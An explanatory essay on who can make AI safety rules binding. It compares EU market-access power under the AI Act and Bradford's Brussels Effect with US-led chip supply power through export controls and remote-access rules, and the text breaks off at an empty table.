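# Who Sets Binding AI Safety Rules When One Bloc Regulates and Another Supplies the Chips

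## Market access and chip supply as two ways to make a rule binding

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most extensive binding law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act also sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most companies that build the strongest of these models are American. They train the models on chips that American firms design and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

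Two groups of governments can put pressure on the same AI companies. The EU, the regulatory bloc, writes the most demanding AI law and enforces it through access to its market. The United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, forms the hardware supply bloc, which controls the design, manufacture and export of advanced AI chips. A developer that wants European customers and needs Nvidia's chips could lose access to either. The dispute is over which loss would make it follow a safety rule it would otherwise ignore.

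### What makes a rule binding

A rule binds an AI developer or user if breaking it leads to an enforceable loss, such as a fine, exclusion from a market or denial of supplies. Assessing any rule therefore means asking who must comply, what they lose if they do not, and whether anyone can impose that loss.

The EU's AI Pact is a voluntary scheme in which the Commission invites companies to meet the main duties of the AI Act, and a company loses nothing by staying out. The Act itself specifies which companies and users it covers, and authorities can fine them or, in extreme cases, take a product off the EU market. Enforcement can still fail, because European authorities cannot collect even a billion-euro fine from a developer with no customers, staff or bank account in Europe.

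A rule about how people build or use AI also differs from a decision about who may have chips. Suppose the US government refuses Nvidia a licence to sell AI chips to a laboratory in Shanghai. The refusal is binding by all three tests: Nvidia must obey it, Nvidia faces penalties if it ships anyway, and American courts can enforce those penalties. But the refusal contains no safety requirement, and the laboratory gets no chips whether it tests its models carefully or not at all.

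In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to block Chinese AI companies from using data centres overseas (Reiners 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). The measure restricts access based on who the user is. To be a safety rule, it would need a condition about the user's conduct, such as requiring a company to test its models for help with biological weapons before it may rent the chips. Governments could write such conditions into chip licences, but until they do, even a long record of enforcing chip controls is not evidence that safety rules are being enforced.

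### Leverage over sales and leverage over inputs

Market-access leverage is the power to impose a rule by making compliance a condition of selling in a market. A large supermarket chain has this power over toymakers. If it stocks only toys that pass a choking test, a toymaker that wants shelf space will run the test, and may well run it on every toy it makes, since two production lines cost more than one.

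Supply leverage is the power to impose a rule by providing a hard-to-replace input only to those who comply. A local gas company has this power over a restaurant that can't get gas anywhere else, because it can refuse to connect the kitchen until an inspector has approved the pipes. It could also refuse because it dislikes the owner, which would be just as effective but would not make the pipes any safer.

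Whether the threat is losing market access or losing chip supply, a company complies if compliance costs less than the loss it expects, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that somebody imposes it. Suppose a rule costs a developer €1 billion a year, and the developer makes €4 billion a year in profit in the EU. If breaking the rule is certain to get it excluded from the EU, it complies. If it puts the chance of exclusion at one in five, the expected loss is €800 million a year, so ignoring the rule is cheaper.

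A developer cut off from a supplier's chips loses the difference between what it can do with those chips and what it can do with the best substitute, which is a different source of loss from being shut out of a market. The loss is the extra 10% if a rival's chip does the same work for 10% more money, but it may be the whole business if no rival exists. Estimates of supply leverage therefore depend heavily on market shares and on the quality of the best substitute.

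### The steps of the chip supply chain

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. Most of the argument about leverage concerns only design, lithography, fabrication, memory and the data centre. Several of these are chokepoints, stages controlled by so few actors that those actors can cut others off.

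American companies design most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Nvidia's chips with over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the remainder. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, from the data vendor WireScreen, puts Nvidia's share at about 92% for 2025, but it counts only discrete graphics processors, which excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those in-house chips are gaining market share. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. This growth has little effect on the US government's leverage, because Broadcom and Google are American too. The main designer outside American jurisdiction is China's Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics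 of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that makes machines that use it. Japan is part of the supply bloc because it supplies materials and other chipmaking equipment.

TSMC dominates contract chipmaking. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts its market share at 75%, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Those figures cover all chips, including cheap ones for cars and household appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. WireScreen puts its 2025 share of leading-edge AI chips at about 90%.

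An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, dominate this market, though SK hynix's lead has narrowed. Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* that Samsung's share of HBM revenue had reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* put SK hynix at 50%, down from 58% a quarter earlier, and the American firm Micron at 18%. Memory may constrain China more than processors do. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

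American companies also own most of the chips once they are installed in data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Many developers rent computing time instead of buying chips. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, found that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

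These shares don't measure government power. Liu and Turobov distinguish where a supplier has its headquarters from where the work happens. Switzerland holds nine positions in the chain through its firms but only one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its firms and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor location establishes that a government controls the activity. TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, but US export-control law reaches them because it covers some foreign goods that depend on American technology.

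### How compute, developers and spending divide

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. No complete register of it exists. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the known AI computing clusters as of July 2025 and gives each region's imports of AI-related hardware. The figures below show both as shares of the world total.

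| | Known AI computing capacity | Imports of AI-related hardware |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 49% |
| China | 18% (a lower bound) | 19% (with Hong Kong) |
| European Union | 4% | 9% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 23% |

The capacity column is based on a sample of perhaps 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and the trade categories behind the import column include some ordinary computer parts. Customs records used by Epoch AI show a similar share for the United States and a smaller one for China: since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report from Taipei by 何 (2026). The same report gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but this overstates its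 share of compute because its chips are weaker on average.

Every estimate of Europe's share of the world's computing power is low. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a figure of about 5%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

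The Commission wants the EU to have 15% of global computing capacity by 2030, Cuomo (2026) reported in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes a proposed regulation to address both the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. Among the projects that the Federal Reserve could identify in mid-2025, the EU had a little over 3% of the capacity planned through 2030. That total leaves out China, and including it would lower the EU's share. Newer projects will have raised the figure, but it would have to rise more than fourfold from its mid-2025 level to reach 15%.

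Developers are even more concentrated than chips. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The EU has Mistral, in Paris, and little else near the frontier. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) lists homegrown models, chips and infrastructure among the things the EU lacks to compete on equal terms.

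Spending follows the same pattern. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments worldwide are spending on data centres. In June 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Europe "quite behind". Zafar (2026) reported his remarks in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, under a headline that put the United States' share of advanced chip purchases at 80%.

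These numbers are a fair guide to supply leverage but a poor one to market-access leverage. A German insurer that uses an American model over the internet imports no chips and builds no data centre, but the developer would lose the insurer's subscription revenue if the EU shut it out. Europe matters more as a customer for AI services than as a buyer of hardware, though it is hard to tell how much more from the figures above.

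### Where the blocs overlap

The division into a bloc that regulates and a bloc that supplies chips is a simplification, and ASML is the most obvious exception. It makes the least replaceable machine in the chip supply chain, but it is based in the EU, and the Dutch government licenses its exports. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would hold ASML to the same restrictions on sales to China as its American competitors, under threat of sanctions. China accounts for around a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to Reiners. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the bloc's own export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). Some Europeans would use the machines as leverage themselves. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026),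 the Dutch commentator Boekestijn proposes that ASML stop supplying the United States if Europe cannot get access to advanced American models.

Still, Europe makes chipmaking machines but few of the advanced chips produced with them. DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* quotes ASML as saying it had sold "absolutely nothing" in the region that year.

The United States supplies chips, but it is also the largest buyer of AI hardware, and the leading developers have their headquarters there. It could in principle use market access, chip supply and ordinary domestic law on the same company. It also relies on Europe more than the label "supplier" implies. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, calls Europe both a vast market and a coproducer of American technology.

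China has regulated generative AI services for its own public since 2023, and it is both the second-largest buyer of AI hardware and a big supplier, so it fits neither bloc. It accounts for 18% of global trade in AI-related goods, ahead of Taiwan's 12%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported by The Asset. Much of that trade is in equipment that others could make at some cost, but rare earths are harder to replace. When Beijing put export controls on them in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies lost supplies too, as Reiners recounts.

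### Four answers

There are four main positions on who sets binding AI safety rules. The first is that the largest market does, because developers will accept EU law to keep their European customers. The second is that whoever controls the chips does, because nobody can build advanced AI without them. The third is that the developers' home government does, chiefly the United States, because it has direct legal authority over the companies. The fourth is that a safety rule will bind widely only if governments make both market access and chip supply conditional on following it.

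## The case that the largest market sets the rules

The argument that the largest market decides rests mainly on the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In her article *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can set rules for much of global commerce without treaties or other governments' cooperation. She expanded the article into a book in 2020, and most people who debate whether the AI Act will spread beyond Europe use her terms.

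Bradford argues that foreign companies would often prefer laxer rules but follow the EU's because giving up their European customers would cost more than complying. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article, distinguishes this from coercion and cooperation because the EU doesn't threaten sanctions and other governments don't sign anything. She also disagrees with the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued that rival standards emerge when great powers want different rules. Bradford thinks the stricter standard wins even then, provided certain conditions hold. If she is right, American companies may follow the AI Act worldwide even while their own government opposes it.

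### Bradford's five conditions

The market has to be large relative to a company's other sales. EU rules on recycling old cars affected Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, but made little difference to American manufacturers, which exported almost no cars there.

A government also needs regulators who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them, including by shutting them out of the market. Bradford calls this regulatory capacity. She thought fast-growing Asian economies would need time to build it, no matter how large their markets were.

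The government has to want strict rules, too. Until the 1980s the United States had the tougher consumer and environmental standards, and European companies adjusted to them. Where EU members disagree, as they do about corporate tax, there is no strict EU rule to spread.

The target of the rule must be unable to move away. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could trade in another financial centre. Consumers mostly stay put, so a company has to serve them on EU terms or not at all. AI fits this condition fairly well, because the AI Act applies to any model a developer sells in Europe, even if its staff, servers and training runs are elsewhere.

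Everything so far explains only why a company would comply inside the EU. For the rule to spread, it must also be costly to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) says this condition matters most in the theory because it explains why companies apply some EU rules everywhere and others only in Europe.

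Splitting can be legally impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the whole deal collapsed, even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Splitting can also be impractical. An American farmer who wants to grow both genetically modified crops and conventional ones for Europe needs separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, and must keep pollen from drifting between the fields. Some farmers grow only EU-approved crops instead. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would meet the EU's chemicals law, wherever it was sold. Companies also consider their reputations, since few want to tell American customers that Europeans get better protection.

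Other products and practices are easy to split by market. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a multinational employer can pay a different minimum wage in every country. Bradford also warned that technology companies that can't separate their European operations today may learn how, because regulation gives them a reason to. This is a serious weakness in the argument for software, because a developer can sometimes switch off a feature for European users with little more than a location check.

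### Company practice and foreign law

Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to apply an EU rule worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rule into their own law. She expects the de facto effect to encourage the de jure one. An exporter that has already paid to meet the EU standard wants its domestic rivals to bear the same cost, so it lobbies its own government to adopt the standard.

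There is little evidence for that link. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) found it demonstrated for only one EU measure, a corporate environmental management scheme. Governments have other reasons to copy EU rules, though. The rules are detailed and available in many languages, which saves a small ministry a lot of drafting, and the EU promotes them in trade talks and standards bodies.

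A developer can follow an EU rule in other countries without being legally bound by it there. Suppose an American developer applies an EU testing requirement to the model it sells in Brazil because one version is cheaper than two. Brazilians benefit, but the developer can drop the practice in Brazil whenever its costs change, and no Brazilian authority can fine it for doing so. The requirement becomes binding in Brazil only once Brazil makes it law.

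### Leaving, splitting or complying everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung turn Bradford's conditions into two decisions. The company first decides whether the EU is still worth serving under the new rule. If it is, the company then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. By then it has committed to developing that product, so the development cost no longer affects the choice. It compares the cost of maintaining two versions with what it would lose by selling the compliant version to everyone, such as running costs and customers who dislike the changes.

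Four quantities are enough for a simple model:

- *P* is the company's profit in the strict market before compliance.
- *C* is the cost of complying there.
- *E* is the extra cost of complying everywhere else.
- *D* is the cost of keeping two versions.

Profit in the rest of the world under laxer rules is a baseline common to all three options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Measured against that baseline, leaving the strict market yields 0, splitting yields *P* − *C* − *D*, and complying worldwide yields *P* − *C* − *E*.

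The table gives the payoffs for an invented company with *P* = 20, *C* = 3, *E* = 5 and *D* = 8, and then shows what happens when one cost changes and the others stay the same.

| | Leave | Split | Comply worldwide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0 | 9 | 12 | Comply worldwide |
| Two versions cost only 2 | 0 | 15 | 12 | Split |
| Compliance in the strict market costs 25 | 0 | −13 | −10 | Leave |

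The size of the strict market appears only in *P*, which helps decide whether the company stays in that market. Whether the rule spreads depends on *E* and *D*. If offering two versions is cheap, the company will comply only within the strict market, however large it is.

The size of the market outside Europe does affect whether the rules spread, because *E* tends to grow with sales there, while much of *D* is a fixed cost. If the invented company doubled its sales outside Europe and *E* rose from 5 to 10, it would split, because complying worldwide would yield 7 and splitting would still yield 9. A developer with most of its customers outside Europe therefore has more reason to build a separate European version than one that earns half its money in Europe.

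### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. An American firm that scores job applicants for a French employer must comply with the Act even if it runs the software in Ohio.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation duties, and providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have additional ones. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models below that line. These rules apply regardless of where the model was trained. The developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building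 such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand technical documents and information about training data. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine.

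The strongest measures, listed on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Before using them, the AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers in it legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas 27 national authorities of uneven strength enforce the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. These powers meet Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity on paper, but staffing is weaker. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the AI Office should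 have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

How much a developer stands to lose depends on how much of its own revenue comes from the EU, but Siegmann and Anderljung's estimates are for the AI market as a whole. The market research firm IDC estimated that Europe, including some countries outside the EU, accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%. The Commission estimated the EU's share at 22% by assuming it would match the EU's share of the software market. An estimate based on the EU's share of world GDP gave 15%, which Siegmann and Anderljung treat as a lower bound.

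All these estimates predate ChatGPT, and a particular developer could be well above or below them, but they give a sense of scale. If a developer earned 15% of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal a fifth of its yearly EU revenue. Withdrawing a model would cost the developer at least its EU revenue from that model for as long as the withdrawal lasted, so the power to withdraw a model is a much bigger threat than the power to fine.

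### Which AI rules might spread

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the Commission's 2021 proposal would probably have both de facto and de jure effects.

| Part of the proposed Act | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Multinationals sell many of these products worldwide |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see EU compliance as a sign of quality |
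| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | EU approval could reassure buyers in contentious fields |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may mean changing a model early in its development |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weakly | A notice is cheap to extend, and also cheap to leave out |
| Credit scoring, policing and other regional or government uses | Unlikely | Suppliers already serve separate national markets |
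| Banned practices | Mostly unlikely | A ban leaves no compliant product to sell elsewhere |

Among the duties for high-risk systems, they expected risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most readily beyond Europe. Much of the cost of meeting these duties is one-off, and customers outside Europe may value systems that meet them. The Commission had estimated that compliance would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

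Their most useful idea for advanced AI is "early forking", where a rule makes a developer split a product into separate versions early in development. A rule that changes what goes into training may require a training run for each version, which is very expensive for the largest models. If the rule only affects a late stage, such as a label on the finished product, the developer can add the label in Europe and omit it elsewhere. In the simple model above, *D* is very large for the training rule and very small for the label.

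A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities is even more likely to spread to other markets. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, the identical model it sells in Canada has been tested too, at no extra cost. The developer can still respond to the results differently by region. For example, it might add a safeguard only for European users or delay the European release.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought governments were most likely to copy EU rules in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They considered China more likely to do so than the United States because China had often borrowed from EU law, but they did not expect the copied rules to restrict the Chinese state's own use of AI. In the United States, they thought individual states, especially California, were more likely than Congress to copy EU rules.

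### How the forecast looks now

Much of the forecast can't be tested yet, because companies don't yet have to follow the high-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but they were not in the 2021 proposal, and Siegmann and Anderljung had noted only that lawmakers might add them.

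Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reviews other scholars' responses to the forecast and calls Siegmann and Anderljung "particularly confident". Their critics tend to doubt different steps of the company's decision. Engler expected a global impact but questioned the cost of splitting, because he thought companies would vary a good deal in their ability to separate their European operations. Gikay worried about companies leaving, arguing that over-regulation would drive innovation away from Europe. Pagallo thought the technology was likely to develop faster than the Act and pointed to the Act's ambiguities, which matter because a company can hardly adopt a rule worldwide if it can't tell what the rule requires.

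Crum himself thinks governments will learn from one another's experiments, with the EU as one participant among several. He argues that the risks of AI are too uncertain for a definitive standard, that the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended, and that the AI market may not stay as concentrated as the rest of the internet economy. The first two points are good reasons to doubt that other governments will copy the Act wholesale. They matter less for the de facto effect, since a developer selling in Europe must follow even an open-ended rule. The third point doesn't fit the most advanced models, which still come from a handful of companies in two countries.

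In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok also finds the effect weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. He notes that governments now want their own language models and their own data restrictions, and that Europe is itself divided over industrial policy. This undercuts Siegmann and Anderljung's simplifying assumption that a product which satisfies the EU satisfies everyone else. If India and Brazil each impose requirements that conflict with Europe's, companies have to make separate versions anyway.

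On the other side, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are American than any other nationality. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but not that they follow it when serving customers outside the EU, because an American company with European customers would have to mention it in any case. The GDPR offers better evidence of what companies do, but that evidence is mixed.

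In a different criticism, reported by Crum, Almada and Radu argue that the Act may spread and do harm as a result. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product-safety law. This approach works best when a company can estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm and reduce the risk before selling the product, as with a faulty medical scanner. It is poorly suited to a loss of dignity, or to many small intrusions on privacy that add up. Companies also assess many high-risk systems themselves, against technical standards that private bodies write. A country that copied the Act could end up with weak protection of rights while believing it had dealt with the problem.

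This criticism is weaker for safety rules in the narrower sense, because checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons is more like testing a scanner than defending free expression. But nobody has good statistics on AI catastrophes either, so their likelihood is still hard to estimate.

### Few AI companies, many buyers

Bradford's theory requires a regulator to have buyers, but not an industry of its own. A developer in San Francisco that loses a German customer loses the same revenue whether or not it has a rival in Munich. Many of the companies in Bradford's examples, such as Google, Microsoft, Dow and General Electric, are American, and Mok observes that the largest technology firms complying with EU rules were never European. Sceptics often ask what right Europe has to make rules for an industry in which it barely competes, but the theory doesn't depend on the answer.

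The lack of European developers could still weaken the theory indirectly, by making the EU less willing to be strict. Bradford wrote in 2014 that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power comes from within the EU. She also thought that European companies that had already paid to meet EU rules would push for the same rules abroad to avoid a disadvantage. With few AI developers at home, the EU has fewer companies to push for its rules abroad and more politicians who blame regulation for the shortage.

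Europe's dependence on foreign models also weakens the Commission's threat to withdraw one from the European market, however large that market becomes. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model, European hospitals, banks and software firms that had built on it would lose it too. Mistral is the only European developer near the frontier, so many of these users would have to turn to another American model or a Chinese one. A developer that knows this may doubt that the Commission would carry out the threat.

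## The case that whoever controls the chips sets the rules

People who think chip supply determines who sets the rules argue that the United States could impose a safety rule on developers abroad by supplying chips only to those that follow it, whether or not they have any American customers. They reason that a developer that gives up its European customers loses revenue but can still build models, while one that loses its supply of advanced chips may soon have nothing competitive to sell anywhere.

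### Watching a network and cutting others off

The general theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that international networks for money, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

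The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, both to gather information and to cut banks off from the network. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions that the US government had pressed for. It cut off several Iranian banks again in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU still supported the agreement and had forbidden European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions, but SWIFT followed American policy because the US Treasury had warned that it could face sanctions too.

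A government with legal authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can make companies hand over information or refuse service. But it doesn't need a large consumer market, and here the theory differs from Bradford's account of the Brussels Effect. The Netherlands has fewer people than Florida, but its licensing of ASML's machines affects every maker of advanced chips.

### Why compute suits this kind of control

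Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI development depends on data, algorithms and compute, and they argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.
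- It is excludable. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another, but a chip in one company's server can't also be in a rival's.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works, so a law can set a numerical threshold.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government needs to control only a handful of companies.

Compute is detectable and quantifiable, which helps a government monitor what developers do. It is also excludable and its supply is concentrated, which helps a government cut off developers' access to it. The EU also relies on compute being quantifiable, since the AI Act uses training compute to identify models that may pose systemic risk.

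Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and that a small specialised model can be dangerous without using much compute. They recommend concentrating on the largest training runs, partly to protect the privacy of ordinary users.

### How American export law reaches foreign-made chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology, described by their technical features. Advanced AI chips are listed under the code 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Before exporting a listed item, a company must check whether BIS requires a licence for that item and destination.

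Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law covering only shipments from the United States wouldn't apply to them. The minimum-content rule, known as *de minimis*, extends US law to foreign products with enough controlled American content. The threshold is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% for products sent to a few heavily sanctioned countries. Under the 25% threshold, a $100,000 server built abroad falls under US law if it contains $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $20,000.

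The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts. It applies if the product is made directly with listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology, and if the rule also covers the product's destination or buyer. TSMC uses American chipmaking equipment, and chip designers rely on American design software, so an advanced chip made in Taiwan normally meets the technology requirement. The version for AI chips covers destinations worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

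The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tighten these rules for particular products. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American law to certain foreign chipmaking machines, some of which can be covered because they contain a single American chip.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence to receive items covered by US law, and some entries activate a special direct product rule. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries with entries of this kind. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries therefore need an American licence to send finished chips to those companies. This applies even if the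 Chinese company designed the chips itself and the foundry is in Taiwan.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. A shipment that would otherwise need no licence requires one if the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. A seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions, because under American law knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and deliberate ignorance is treated as evidence of that awareness.

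The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Like the EU, BIS may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no assets within its reach. But it can stop that company's next shipment of chips, and this threat works as long as the company needs American technology.

### How many chips reach the threshold

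The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), a measure BIS adopted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. The speed excludes the extra performance manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

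Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The new rule's threshold is a TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 758 H200s. The table gives the same calculation for an older and a newer chip, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
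| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

Servers commonly hold eight of these chips, so 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers would reach the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200. That cluster would be about 2.7 times the threshold.

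Earlier controls were based mainly on how powerful each chip was, while the new rule also considers how much computing power a customer can use at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift towards managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time, which requires more compliance work than blocking individual shipments.

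### A Taiwanese-made chip in a Malaysian data centre

Chinese companies could once legally get around the chip controls by renting time on chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that firms such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had "unfettered access" through foreign cloud providers. It also found about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built in Malaysia within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024.

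The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It requires a licence for the chips themselves if a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to certain companies, but it doesn't declare that logging in to a computer is an export. The requirement applies when the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

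A Malaysian company might install an Nvidia chip, made by TSMC in Taiwan, in a data centre and rent capacity to a Singaporean start-up whose parent company is in Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule would bring the chip under US law. The start-up's registration in Singapore would make no difference, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent.

Two licence requirements can then apply. One covers advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. The other covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

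| Situation in the Malaysian data centre | Who needs a licence | By when |
|---|---|---|
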